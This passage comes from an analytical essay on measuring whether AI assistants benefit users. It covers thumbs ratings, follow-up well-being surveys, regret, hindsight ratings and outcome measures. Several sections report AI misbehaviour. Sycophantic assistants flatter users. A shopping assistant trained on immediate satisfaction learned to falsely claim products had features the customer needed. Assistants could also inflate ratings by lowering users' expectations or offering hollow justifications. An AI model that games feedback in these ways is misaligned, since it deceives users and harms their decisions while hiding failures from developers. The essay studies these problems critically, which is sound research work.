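The result is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the researchers think problem cases may be over-represented among rated conversations. The pattern held within each topic, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code, the kind of shortcut Nie and colleagues warned about. But in the risky conversations, users often accepted a script by saying something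 like "perfect". If the classifier took that as a sign of excessive deference, it was partly selecting conversations with happy users.

Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users noticed these risks and disliked them, their ratings should reflect it. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most frequent of the severe risks, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations, so most thumbs-up ratings have nothing to do with it.

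Sharma and colleagues also cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, an experimental study by Myra Cheng and others. It found that talking to a sycophantic model about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship. Such advice could still earn a thumbs-up. A woman who has fallen out with her sister will probably enjoy reading that her sister behaved badly, and she can't compare the reply with one that would have got them talking again. The sister might have the best evidence about the advice, but she can't rate it.

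### What users know that automatic judges don't

Developers could replace user ratings with grades from another language model. The user's courtesy and relief would no longer affect the grade, but it would leave out the judgment of the only person who knows what she wanted and what happened when she tried the answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much that knowledge helps. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or removing a crucial line from a command. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for the larger model, and from 43 to 78 per cent for the smaller one.

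The researchers next tested an automatic judge, a stronger model that compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, the judge correctly chose it 81 per cent of the time for the smaller model's revisions, but only 55 per cent of the time for the larger model's. Capable judges seem to miss the errors that capable models miss by themselves. In real conversations the judge did worse still, choosing the corrected answer in 34 per cent of such cases for the larger model. That figure is less reliable, because people checking a sample often disagreed with the software about whether a problem had been fixed.

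These were written comments. A thumbs-down gives a developer much less information than "you deleted the line that limits this to inactive accounts", but it can still show which answers to look at. OpenAI considers the signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also give one when the assistant rightly refuses a request. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely reward them.

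Whether a reaction is worth learning from depends heavily on what the user could see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small language models every night on the day's attempts that a simulated user seemed to have approved. In a simulated shop, the shopper knew whether the purchase was right. When the shopper gave plain verdicts and the software read them without error, after two weeks three of five models performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. The other two barely improved, because shoppers said "perfect" so rarely that there was little to learn from.

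Kongsilp then made the shoppers more polite. Some gave up with remarks such as "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program that interpreted their reactions mistook a few of these remarks for praise. After learning from the misread remarks on the first night, three of five models almost stopped buying anything. A stricter program, which first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, mostly prevented this.

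Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately could not help in the last experiment, where models worked as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had really cancelled a flight, for example. They thanked it sincerely, and the program correctly classified their thanks as sincere, but 80 per cent of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the share of airline tasks that the larger of the two models solved fell from 25 to 2 per cent when it learned from customers' reactions, and rose from 28 to 35 per cent when it learned from true outcomes.

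The models were tiny by current standards, all the users were simulated, and the last experiment had only three runs of each kind. The smaller model didn't collapse. But none of this affects the reason for the failure, which is that no method of interpreting a person's reaction can reveal knowledge the person doesn't have.

### Which utility, for which tasks

A thumbs-up on a single answer is closest to a mixture of the user's instant utility as she finishes reading and her predicted utility from whatever she plans to do with the answer. It is weaker evidence of decision utility than it seems, because she saw no alternative and gave up nothing by clicking. It can't measure the total experienced utility of a conversation, let alone of the following week. At the end of a long conversation, it may include some remembered utility if she uses the rating on the last reply to judge all of them.

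The mixture depends on the task, mainly because users know different things when they click.

| Task | What the user knows when she clicks | What a thumbs-up mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| A script she has run | Whether it works on her example | The result |
| A summary of a report she has read | Whether it matches what she remembers | Quality, as far as she can check it |
| An explanation of a blood test | Whether it is clear and reassuring | Relief and trust |
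| Advice about a quarrel | Whether it takes her side | Feeling supported, and a forecast |
| A chat for company | How she feels just then | Instant utility |

A thumbs-up is good evidence that the script works, provided the developer allows for which users leave ratings, but users can miss a security hole that causes trouble next year. For a chat, it is reasonable evidence of how the user felt at one moment, which may well be the end of the conversation. It is weakest for the blood test and the quarrel, where people most need the answer to be right and are least able to judge whether it is.

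A developer can reduce some of these problems and still use thumbs ratings. Asking a random sample of users to rate a reply, and getting most of them to answer, would reduce the bias in the printer example. Comparing replies to the same request would remove the advantage of popular topics. If users rated the script after it had run, rather than when it appeared on the screen, they would be reporting how well it worked instead of predicting it. Advice about a quarrel would need a much longer wait, and a hindsight rating, given once the user has seen what followed, would still come from only one side of the quarrel.

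## What a survey weeks later measures

Researchers who survey users weeks after a conversation can ask about the users' lives as well as the assistant's replies. They usually ask how a person has felt lately, how satisfied she is with her life, or whether the assistant helped. Three weeks after sending her resignation letter, the woman could answer sincerely and accurately that she has been anxious most days, that she is more satisfied with her life than she was in the spring, and that the assistant was a great help.

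Her report of recent anxiety is the closest of the three to experienced utility, although she has to sum up the weeks from memory. Her satisfaction measures evaluated well-being, a judgment of how life is going overall, in which feelings are only one consideration. Her statement that the assistant helped is a causal claim, and to know whether it is true, she would have to know how the three weeks would have gone without the assistant. Many quarrels end on their own, and someone who asked for advice in the meantime may well credit the advice.

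### Why feelings and satisfaction come apart

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They also said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of the previous day. Higher income went with higher ladder ratings at all income levels, but with better feelings only up to about $75,000 a year. Income and education were more closely linked to ladder ratings, while loneliness and poor health were more closely linked to feelings.

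Part of the difference came from the wording of the questions. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that when people rated their feelings at random moments on a continuous scale, the ratings kept rising well beyond $75,000. He, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed his data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) and found a plateau only among the unhappiest fifth of people, starting at about $100,000. The 2010 questions had allowed only yes or no, and most people said yes to the pleasant feelings, so the answers could separate miserable people from the rest but couldn't show who was contented and who was delighted.

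Chatbot trials can have the same problem. Many use short screening questionnaires for depression, on which a person with no symptoms already has the best possible score and can't improve. The results also depend on which question the survey asks. If the income study is a guide, relief from loneliness should affect people's reports of recent feelings more than their answers on the ladder, while a better job should affect the ladder more.

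The main argument for asking about satisfaction is that it lets people decide what counts. The parent with the tiring job can give her life a high score because of what the job pays for, whereas a mood survey would mainly record that she is tired.

### What distorts the answers

People's current mood can affect how they judge their whole lives. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days, and those called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives. The weather's effect is probably small, since Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost none in 2013 among more than a million Americans. Random assignment also spreads passing moods evenly across the groups in a trial. But it can't balance out a mood that the chat has just produced, which is a good reason to wait before asking.

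Waiting weeks to survey users creates other problems. A user who was delighted at first by how quickly an assistant sorted her e-mail may feel nothing about it a month later, an effect psychologists call adaptation. A survey in the fourth week would correctly show no gain in her mood but miss her earlier delight. Her standards may also have risen, which would lower her ratings even if she felt as good as before.

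Changed standards are a particular problem for a developer training an assistant to raise life satisfaction, because the assistant could raise survey scores by persuading users to expect less from their marriages. That is sometimes good advice, but the scores would rise even when it was bad advice.

Some participants also don't answer the later survey. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who used companion chatbots, only 439 participants (37.1 per cent) completed the second survey, and 108 of them had given up chatbots. Losing so many participants can badly distort an average. Suppose a chatbot raises the well-being of 500 users by one point and lowers that of another 500 by one point. If half of the first group but only a quarter of the second answer the later survey, the average change will appear to be a gain of a third of a point, although it is actually zero.

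People's lives change over a few weeks whether or not they use a chatbot. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness fell in the control group too, so the chatbot could account for at most part of the drop among its users.

### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with versions of the model that differed in how cautious and specific their advice was and whether they had the person's background details. The ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

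By then, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Even among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. But the advice and hobby groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

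The researchers also combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Several of the questionnaires normally ask about the past two weeks, and a 20-minute chat can't change what happened in them, so the early gap probably reflects people's mood after talking about their problems.

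The trial shows that personal advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies. Scores returned to roughly where they had started, but no group went without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether either kind of conversation helped.

The hobby group helps to rule out some conclusions about the effects of personal advice. People who followed personal advice had improved by 0.11 more at the second survey than people who didn't, but the gap was 0.17 for advice about hobbies, so the first gap isn't good evidence that the personal advice works. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. Similarly, about 6 to 8 per cent of people in the advice groups developed markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the rate was much the same in the hobby group, so this isn't good evidence that personal advice did harm.

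Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. It also raised later well-being by 0.05 compared with advice without those details, but not above the hobby group's level.

### Agreement and other people

Researchers can also ask about one part of life, such as a user's contact with other people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that took this approach with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm. All three assistants used the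 same version of GPT-4o, which tends to affirm what users say, so the researchers used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher |
| How much better people felt understood by humans than by the AI | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 |
| Preference for asking friends and family for advice rather than the AI | 0.37 points smaller |
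| Satisfaction with social contact (7-point scale) | 5.51, compared with 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
| Emotional well-being | No clear difference |

The gap in social satisfaction is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. The group without AI didn't take the weekly surveys that measured social satisfaction, so the sycophantic assistant may have lowered it or the neutral one may have raised it.

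People spent as much time with others as before, so Ibrahim and colleagues think that people's perceptions changed rather than their behaviour. They may have judged others more strictly after getting used to an assistant that always seems to understand them. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them.

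But people can spend the same number of hours together and enjoy them less. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused than the other assistants', and people who acted on it may have had worse conversations. A further experiment with 1,099 people counts somewhat against this, because one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, although twelve might have. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask both groups to rate the same written description of an evening with a friend. If the group that used the sycophantic assistant rated it lower, their standards had probably changed.

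In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without being told which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on these choices would release the version whose users were less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial.

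### Heavier use and repeated use

Ibrahim and colleagues controlled how often people talked to the assistant. In everyday life people decide this for themselves, which makes the effects of heavy use hard to measure. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. But participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

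People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, even allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, and allowing for her loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for that. A better test would randomly vary how much people use the chatbot, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media by paying some people to use it less.

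On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with, and holidays or the time of year could explain either change.

Even the comparison between voice and text is hard to interpret. For the same amount of use, people with a voice version ended the month slightly less lonely than people using text. But people with the engaging voice talked for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Because the researchers held usage time constant, their comparison leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping people talking, which a developer would want to include.

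*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied whether personalisation changes how people respond to repeated use. In this Google DeepMind study, people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model used summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. With all three, people felt closer to the model each day and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation had no clear effect on these trends.

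Akbulut and colleagues report that people became less comfortable asking other humans for advice after using the version with memory or the version without personal information, but not after using the version with a profile. The researchers suggest that a model that draws on a stored profile may seem more machine-like, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend.

The final survey came straight after the fifth conversation, so it can't show whether these changes lasted even a week. The study also had no group without AI. The analysis covered only the 992 of 1,107 participants who completed all five sessions, and people who found the model tiresome may have been more likely to leave.

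### Do assistants seem more understanding over time?

In two of the longer trials, people's sense of being understood by an AI changed in opposite directions as they kept talking to it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, it rose slightly over three weeks with both the sycophantic and neutral assistants, and more steeply with the sycophantic one. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, it fell by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and faster with warmer versions of the AI.

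The timing and content of the questions may explain much of the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation, when the assistant's last reply was still fresh. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week, and their measure also included how connected people felt to the AI and whether it seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings. Someone who gets better at explaining her problems may feel better understood in each conversation. She may still feel less connected to the chatbot overall because she has begun to recognise its stock phrases.

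The conversations also differed in topic and frequency. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people chose a personal problem to discuss four times a week. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people talked every weekday, and half of them discussed British policy, which gives a chatbot less about the person to understand. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because Kirk and colleagues report a decline across all conditions.

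The assistant's style may also matter. Jokes and claims of shared experience, typical of the warm versions, could lose their appeal faster than agreement about a new problem. But people also felt increasingly understood by the neutral assistant, so agreement can't fully explain the rise. The trials also used different underlying models. Asking both sets of questions about the same assistant in one trial would show how much the results depend on the measure.

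The trials conflict less when a developer uses them to choose between versions. In both, people felt better understood by the warm or sycophantic versions than by the cold or neutral ones, but their emotional well-being was no better with the warm or sycophantic versions.

### What a null result shows

What we can learn from a null result depends on how large an effect the trial could have missed. If the well-being score used by Luettgau and colleagues has a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, advice is unlikely to have raised well-being by over 0.04 standard deviations more than a chat about hobbies did, on average. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the plausible difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was at most 0.05 standard deviations either way. Both trials could probably have detected an effect as large as that of giving up Facebook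 for four weeks, which raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

The average effect can be small even when a few people are greatly affected. Suppose career advice leads one person in 40 to a better job, which raises her well-being by a full standard deviation. The average gain is 0.025 standard deviations, too small for the advice trial to rule out. If the same advice leads another person in 40 into a mistake that lowers his well-being by as much, the average effect is zero, although the assistant has greatly changed the lives of one person in 20. Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm and found no difference between the groups, but they looked for symptoms within three weeks, and a job taken on bad advice might take longer to go wrong.

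The advice trial also tested very little advice, since the conversation took up only 20 minutes of the about 280 waking hours in two and a half weeks. Few people would expect one talk with a friend to change how satisfied they were with their lives weeks later, even if they were glad of it. A survey of general well-being could therefore miss a real benefit or harm from a few conversations.

A question about the specific problem may detect more than one about life in general, which mixes people's feelings about the problem with their feelings about work, money and everything else. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. A month later, users' distress about the break-up had fallen by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 points in the control group, a difference of about a quarter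 of a standard deviation. This result is less certain than those at one week because it comes from an exploratory analysis and only 173 people answered the one-month survey.

A narrow question has the opposite weakness, because the problem it covers can improve while something else gets worse. An assistant might relieve a woman's distress about a quarrel by convincing her that she is better off without her sister. The researchers would learn about the harm to that relationship only if they also asked about her family.

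## Regret and ratings given in hindsight

A follow-up survey can also ask whether a person regrets what she did. Regret is the bad feeling that comes with thinking that things would now be better if one had decided differently. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* contrasts regret, which requires imagining other circumstances, with basic emotions such as anger, which even a newborn can feel. Regret also usually involves a sense of responsibility. In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) asked 77 people about the biggest regrets of their lives, and only 10 of the 213 regrets concerned events outside the person's control, such as having had polio as a child.

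### Kinds of regret

People can regret how a decision turned out or how they made it. The woman who sent the resignation letter may regret the outcome if she spends seven months unemployed, but still think she had good reasons to leave. If she finds a better job, she may be glad she left and still wish she had slept on it. Some Claude users who sent messages Claude had drafted seem to have regretted how they decided. Sharma and colleagues report phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition."

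Questionnaires often combine the two. The five items of the Decision Regret Scale cover, among other things, whether the decision was wise and whether it did harm. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used this scale in an experiment about AI at work, in which people read a story and rated the regret they felt in the role of the employee. This imagined regret can differ from what people feel after their own decisions. Anticipated regret, the regret someone expects before choosing, can be wrong like other forecasts of feelings, but it still matters because people take it into account when they choose.

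Regrets also differ in whether they are about something a person did or didn't do. In a scenario by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr George switched his shares to another company, and Mr Paul considered switching but didn't. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had done the opposite. Ninety-two per cent of people thought George would feel more regret. Yet when Gilovich and Medvec asked 60 adults by telephone about their own lives, 75 per cent said they felt more regret about things they hadn't done. In the interviews, 11 of the regrets were about not pursuing an interest, and nobody regretted time spent developing a skill or hobby.

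Gilovich and Medvec argue that actions hurt more at first and failures to act hurt more in the long run. The evidence is mixed. In 2022, Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies, with 988 Americans according to Silicon Canals. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* records that three supported the pattern, with weaker effects, but the fourth, which asked people about their own recent and lifetime regrets, did not. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* found that people had more regrets about inaction, but their regrets about actions were slightly more intense, and time did not change that.

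Kahneman doubted that old regrets about inaction trouble people much. He and the two original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec, settled part of the dispute in joint studies. *Varieties of regret*, their joint paper, reports that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction can bring either wistfulness or despair.

If the shift is real, how long after a decision people are surveyed affects which advice looks bad. A survey after two weeks would count heavily against an assistant that encouraged people to act, while a survey after ten years would count against one that told them to wait.

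### Ratings that change after two days

Regret seems a better signal than satisfaction because the person has seen at least some of the consequences instead of having to forecast them all. A person who regrets a choice also compares it with an alternative, as a developer must when choosing between two replies. However, the person can only imagine how the alternative would have gone.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues collected ratings from real users both at the time and in hindsight. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation when they discussed a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, and again when they opened an e-mail that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation. The researchers got both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

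Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those. Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 cases and rose in three. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube, and got less food than she expected. She had not rated that conversation through the extension.

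This is weak evidence of a general decline, partly because about 69 per cent of the recorded conversations were about homework. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the study tested five kinds of rating, so this result could easily be chance. A matching e-mail doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Being asked repeatedly may have made people more critical, as one participant said it did. The study does show that a second rating can contain information that the first lacked.

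### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate ratings are worse than incomplete, because an assistant can raise them by making people too optimistic. They define a person's utility as the total value of what happens after the conversation, with later events counting somewhat less. A rating can estimate that utility in two ways:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

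hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution, and EU(s) is the utility the person can expect in that state. The two values differ only in the probabilities they use. b(s) is the probability the person assigns to s after the conversation, and the assistant can influence it. P(s) comes from a separate model of the world that is not given the conversation.

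Suppose a customer needs 8K, and the cheapest television has a 10 per cent chance of having it. Buying it is worth +1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant tells her the true chance, she expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from buying it, so she doesn't buy it and scores 0. If the assistant persuades her that the chance is 95 per cent, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9 and buys it. The lie raises the foresight value from 0 to 0.9 and lowers the hindsight value from 0 to −0.8.

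The model of the world can be wrong about televisions, and its errors will distort the training. But the assistant can't create such errors by talking to the customer, so it gains nothing from raising her hopes.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater who sees far enough ahead will choose almost as if she had seen everything. How far she needs to see depends on how quickly later events lose weight. If each day counts 1 per cent less than the day before, a rater who has seen 30 days could miss up to 73 per cent of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. She would need to see about 300 days to bring that below 5 per cent. The proof assumes that raters make only random errors about what they have seen.

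### Training a shopping assistant

The main experiment used simulated shopping. A customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The assistant had a table of each product's features, with some entries unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. Each visit received a score for true utility:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the needed feature scored −1.
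- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 therefore scored 0.8.

The training used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people to simulate the customer, the purchase, its outcome and the feedback. The model compared visits to two shops and picked the more satisfactory service. It did this either straight after the conversation (immediate feedback) or after it was shown whether the purchase met the customer's need (partial hindsight). The table gives results for the smaller of the two assistants, Llama-2-7B, after reinforcement learning. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

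| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The lowest possible score is −1 and only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something that didn't meet their need and would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training raised utility instead, even when a weaker model simulated the outcomes. The same pattern appeared when assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

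The assistant had learned to lie about the products. In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it was present 11.8 per cent of the time before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9 per cent of the time after. When the table left the feature unspecified, training raised the rate of such claims from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The assistant's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell what was true but had become less likely to report it.

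Hindsight training also helped somewhat outside shopping, though it barely changed sycophancy. On tests of whether models make things up, the hindsight-trained version of Llama-3-8B averaged 50 per cent correct, against 43 per cent for the version trained on immediate feedback and 44 per cent for the original.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

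| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One assistant was much worse, but the first ratings barely showed it. A developer who compared the two by satisfaction at the end of the conversation would have found them equally good.

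The experiment is weaker evidence about regret in ordinary life. It took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money, and the "hindsight" was a message shown straight after the first rating. Participants also had a fixed requirement, so a buyer who needed 8K and got 4K had an obvious reason to return the television, whereas someone looking back on a career change has no such requirement to check.

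It is also uncertain how well the simulated rater represents people. In a separate test, its preference between two shops matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 70 per cent, and the majority preference doesn't show how many people disagreed.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) later extended the idea by using a model's projections of the long-term consequences of advice as feedback, and reports a substantial improvement. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses "hindsight" in a narrower sense. It shows the model the user's next message, such as a correction, and treats words in the model's earlier answer that now look less likely as probable mistakes. This works on ordinary conversations, but the user has usually had only moments to find out whether the answer was good. None of these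 studies trained an assistant on ratings that real people gave days or weeks later.

### Luck and blame

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was knowable when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought worse of the same medical decision when the patient did badly. If an assistant rightly recommends an operation with a 90 per cent success rate, a tenth of the patients who follow its advice could therefore blame it.

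With enough patients, much of this luck averages out. Hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, so a simulation can show raters several outcomes instead of one. But averaging ratings can still favour harmful advice when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose 100 people ask about a mole, and two of the moles are cancerous. If the assistant tells everyone to ignore it, 98 people are glad to have saved a morning and rate the advice 5 out of 5, and two rate it 1, for an average of 4.92. If it sends everyone to a doctor, the 98 who lost a morning might rate the advice 4 and the other two would rate it 5, for an average of 4.02. The dangerous advice gets the higher average because ratings can't go below 1, however severe the harm. A developer would have to record how much harm people suffered as well as how they rated the advice.

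Knowing the outcome also changes what people think they could have foreseen. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't know, an effect called hindsight bias. A user whose new employer goes bankrupt may feel that the assistant should have predicted it. Training on such complaints could produce an assistant that warns everyone considering a job that the employer might go bankrupt.

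The developer can avoid part of this problem by asking users only what happened, then having someone who sees only the information the assistant had judge whether a warning was reasonable. Gebreegziabher and colleagues keep the first rating to compare it with the second. This at least preserves what the user thought before she knew the result, even if she later sincerely believes she distrusted the advice all along.

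People can also talk themselves out of regret. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* found that people who felt more justified in a decision tended to regret it less. They may have had better reasons, but an assistant could exploit the connection by supplying reasons that only sound good. If it tells the woman who resigned that she "had to put herself first", she may feel less regret about resigning without being any better off. Her answers to factual questions, such as whether she has found work, are harder to influence this way, but they can't settle whether leaving was worth it to her.

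### Advice that nobody regrets

An assistant trained to minimise regret may give overly cautious advice. Suppose that encouraging people to change jobs makes 80 per cent of them better off by five points and 20 per cent worse off by five, for an average gain of three. Advising them to stay and ask for a small rise makes everyone better off by one point. If only the people who end up worse off feel regret, 20 per cent regret the bolder advice and nobody regrets the cautious advice, although the bolder advice does three times as much good on average.

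The human study had a gap of this kind. People who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products, so they could not regret missing a good one. An assistant that talked everyone out of buying would therefore have caused no returns. The hindsight-trained assistant did not do this, since its customers averaged 0.43 and buying nothing scores 0. But it learned from overall preferences between two shops, and training on the return rate alone might have given a different result.

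Developers can partly correct for this by counting gains as well as losses and asking people about chances they missed. Some users may still prefer the cautious advice because they couldn't cope with a five-point loss, which is a good reason to ask about their circumstances before encouraging them to take a risk. People who stayed in their jobs also can't report what the other job would have been like. Developers could randomly vary the advice and compare the groups, but few would want to do this with career advice.

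### Shaping the later rating

A rating given after the outcome still can't reflect facts that the user never learns. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only option A met the requirement, so the customer bought it. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer would have learned only that the racks were adjustable, and so would have had no reason to complain.

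The researchers describe this as a shortcoming of partial hindsight. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the rater full information, and found that satisfaction and utility then rose together. A shop can provide that information because it has a list of its dishwashers and their prices, but nobody has such a list for the jobs a person didn't take or the conversations she didn't have with her sister.

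The formulas also assume that the customer's preferences don't change. She needs 8K before the conversation and still needs it afterwards, so the outcome can show that the assistant misled her. If the assistant instead persuades her that picture quality was never important, she may keep the television and sincerely report no regret.

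## Task and life outcomes as a target

An outcome measure gives the same result whether the user thinks well or badly of the assistant, provided nothing else about her situation differs. It records a fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, which wouldn't change if the assistant persuaded the owner that picture quality never mattered. The utility score in the simulated shop was an outcome measure, and so are a blood test result and a mark from an examiner who doesn't know how the student revised.

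The user can still supply the information. "I've been out of work since May" is true or false whatever she thinks of the assistant, whereas "the assistant helped my career" is her opinion about a cause. Other people can also judge outcomes. Doctors who review a stranger's medical notes for errors may be mistaken, but their verdict won't depend on how charming the assistant was to the patient.

Some outcomes are much closer to the conversation than others. The table uses the trainee who had an assistant write her report.

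| Outcome | For the trainee | Usual delay | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the task | Whether the report is accurate | Hours or days | How well she explained the job |
| Lasting ability | Whether she can write one unaided | Weeks or months | Her other practice and teaching |
| Life outcome | Her income, health and relationships | Months or years | Her employer, her family, the economy and luck |

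An assistant that writes a user's whole report may produce a very good report at the expense of her skills. Making her draft it herself may improve her skills but result in a worse report. Nobody can tell at the time whether the report or her skills will matter more to her income.

### Health and skill as good in themselves

A hedonist values the trainee's skill for the satisfaction it brings or the humiliation it prevents, and a desire theorist values it if the trainee wants it. Both treat the skill only as a means or a sign. Objective-list theorists can treat it as part of the target, along with outcomes such as friendship, but even they treat income as a proxy.

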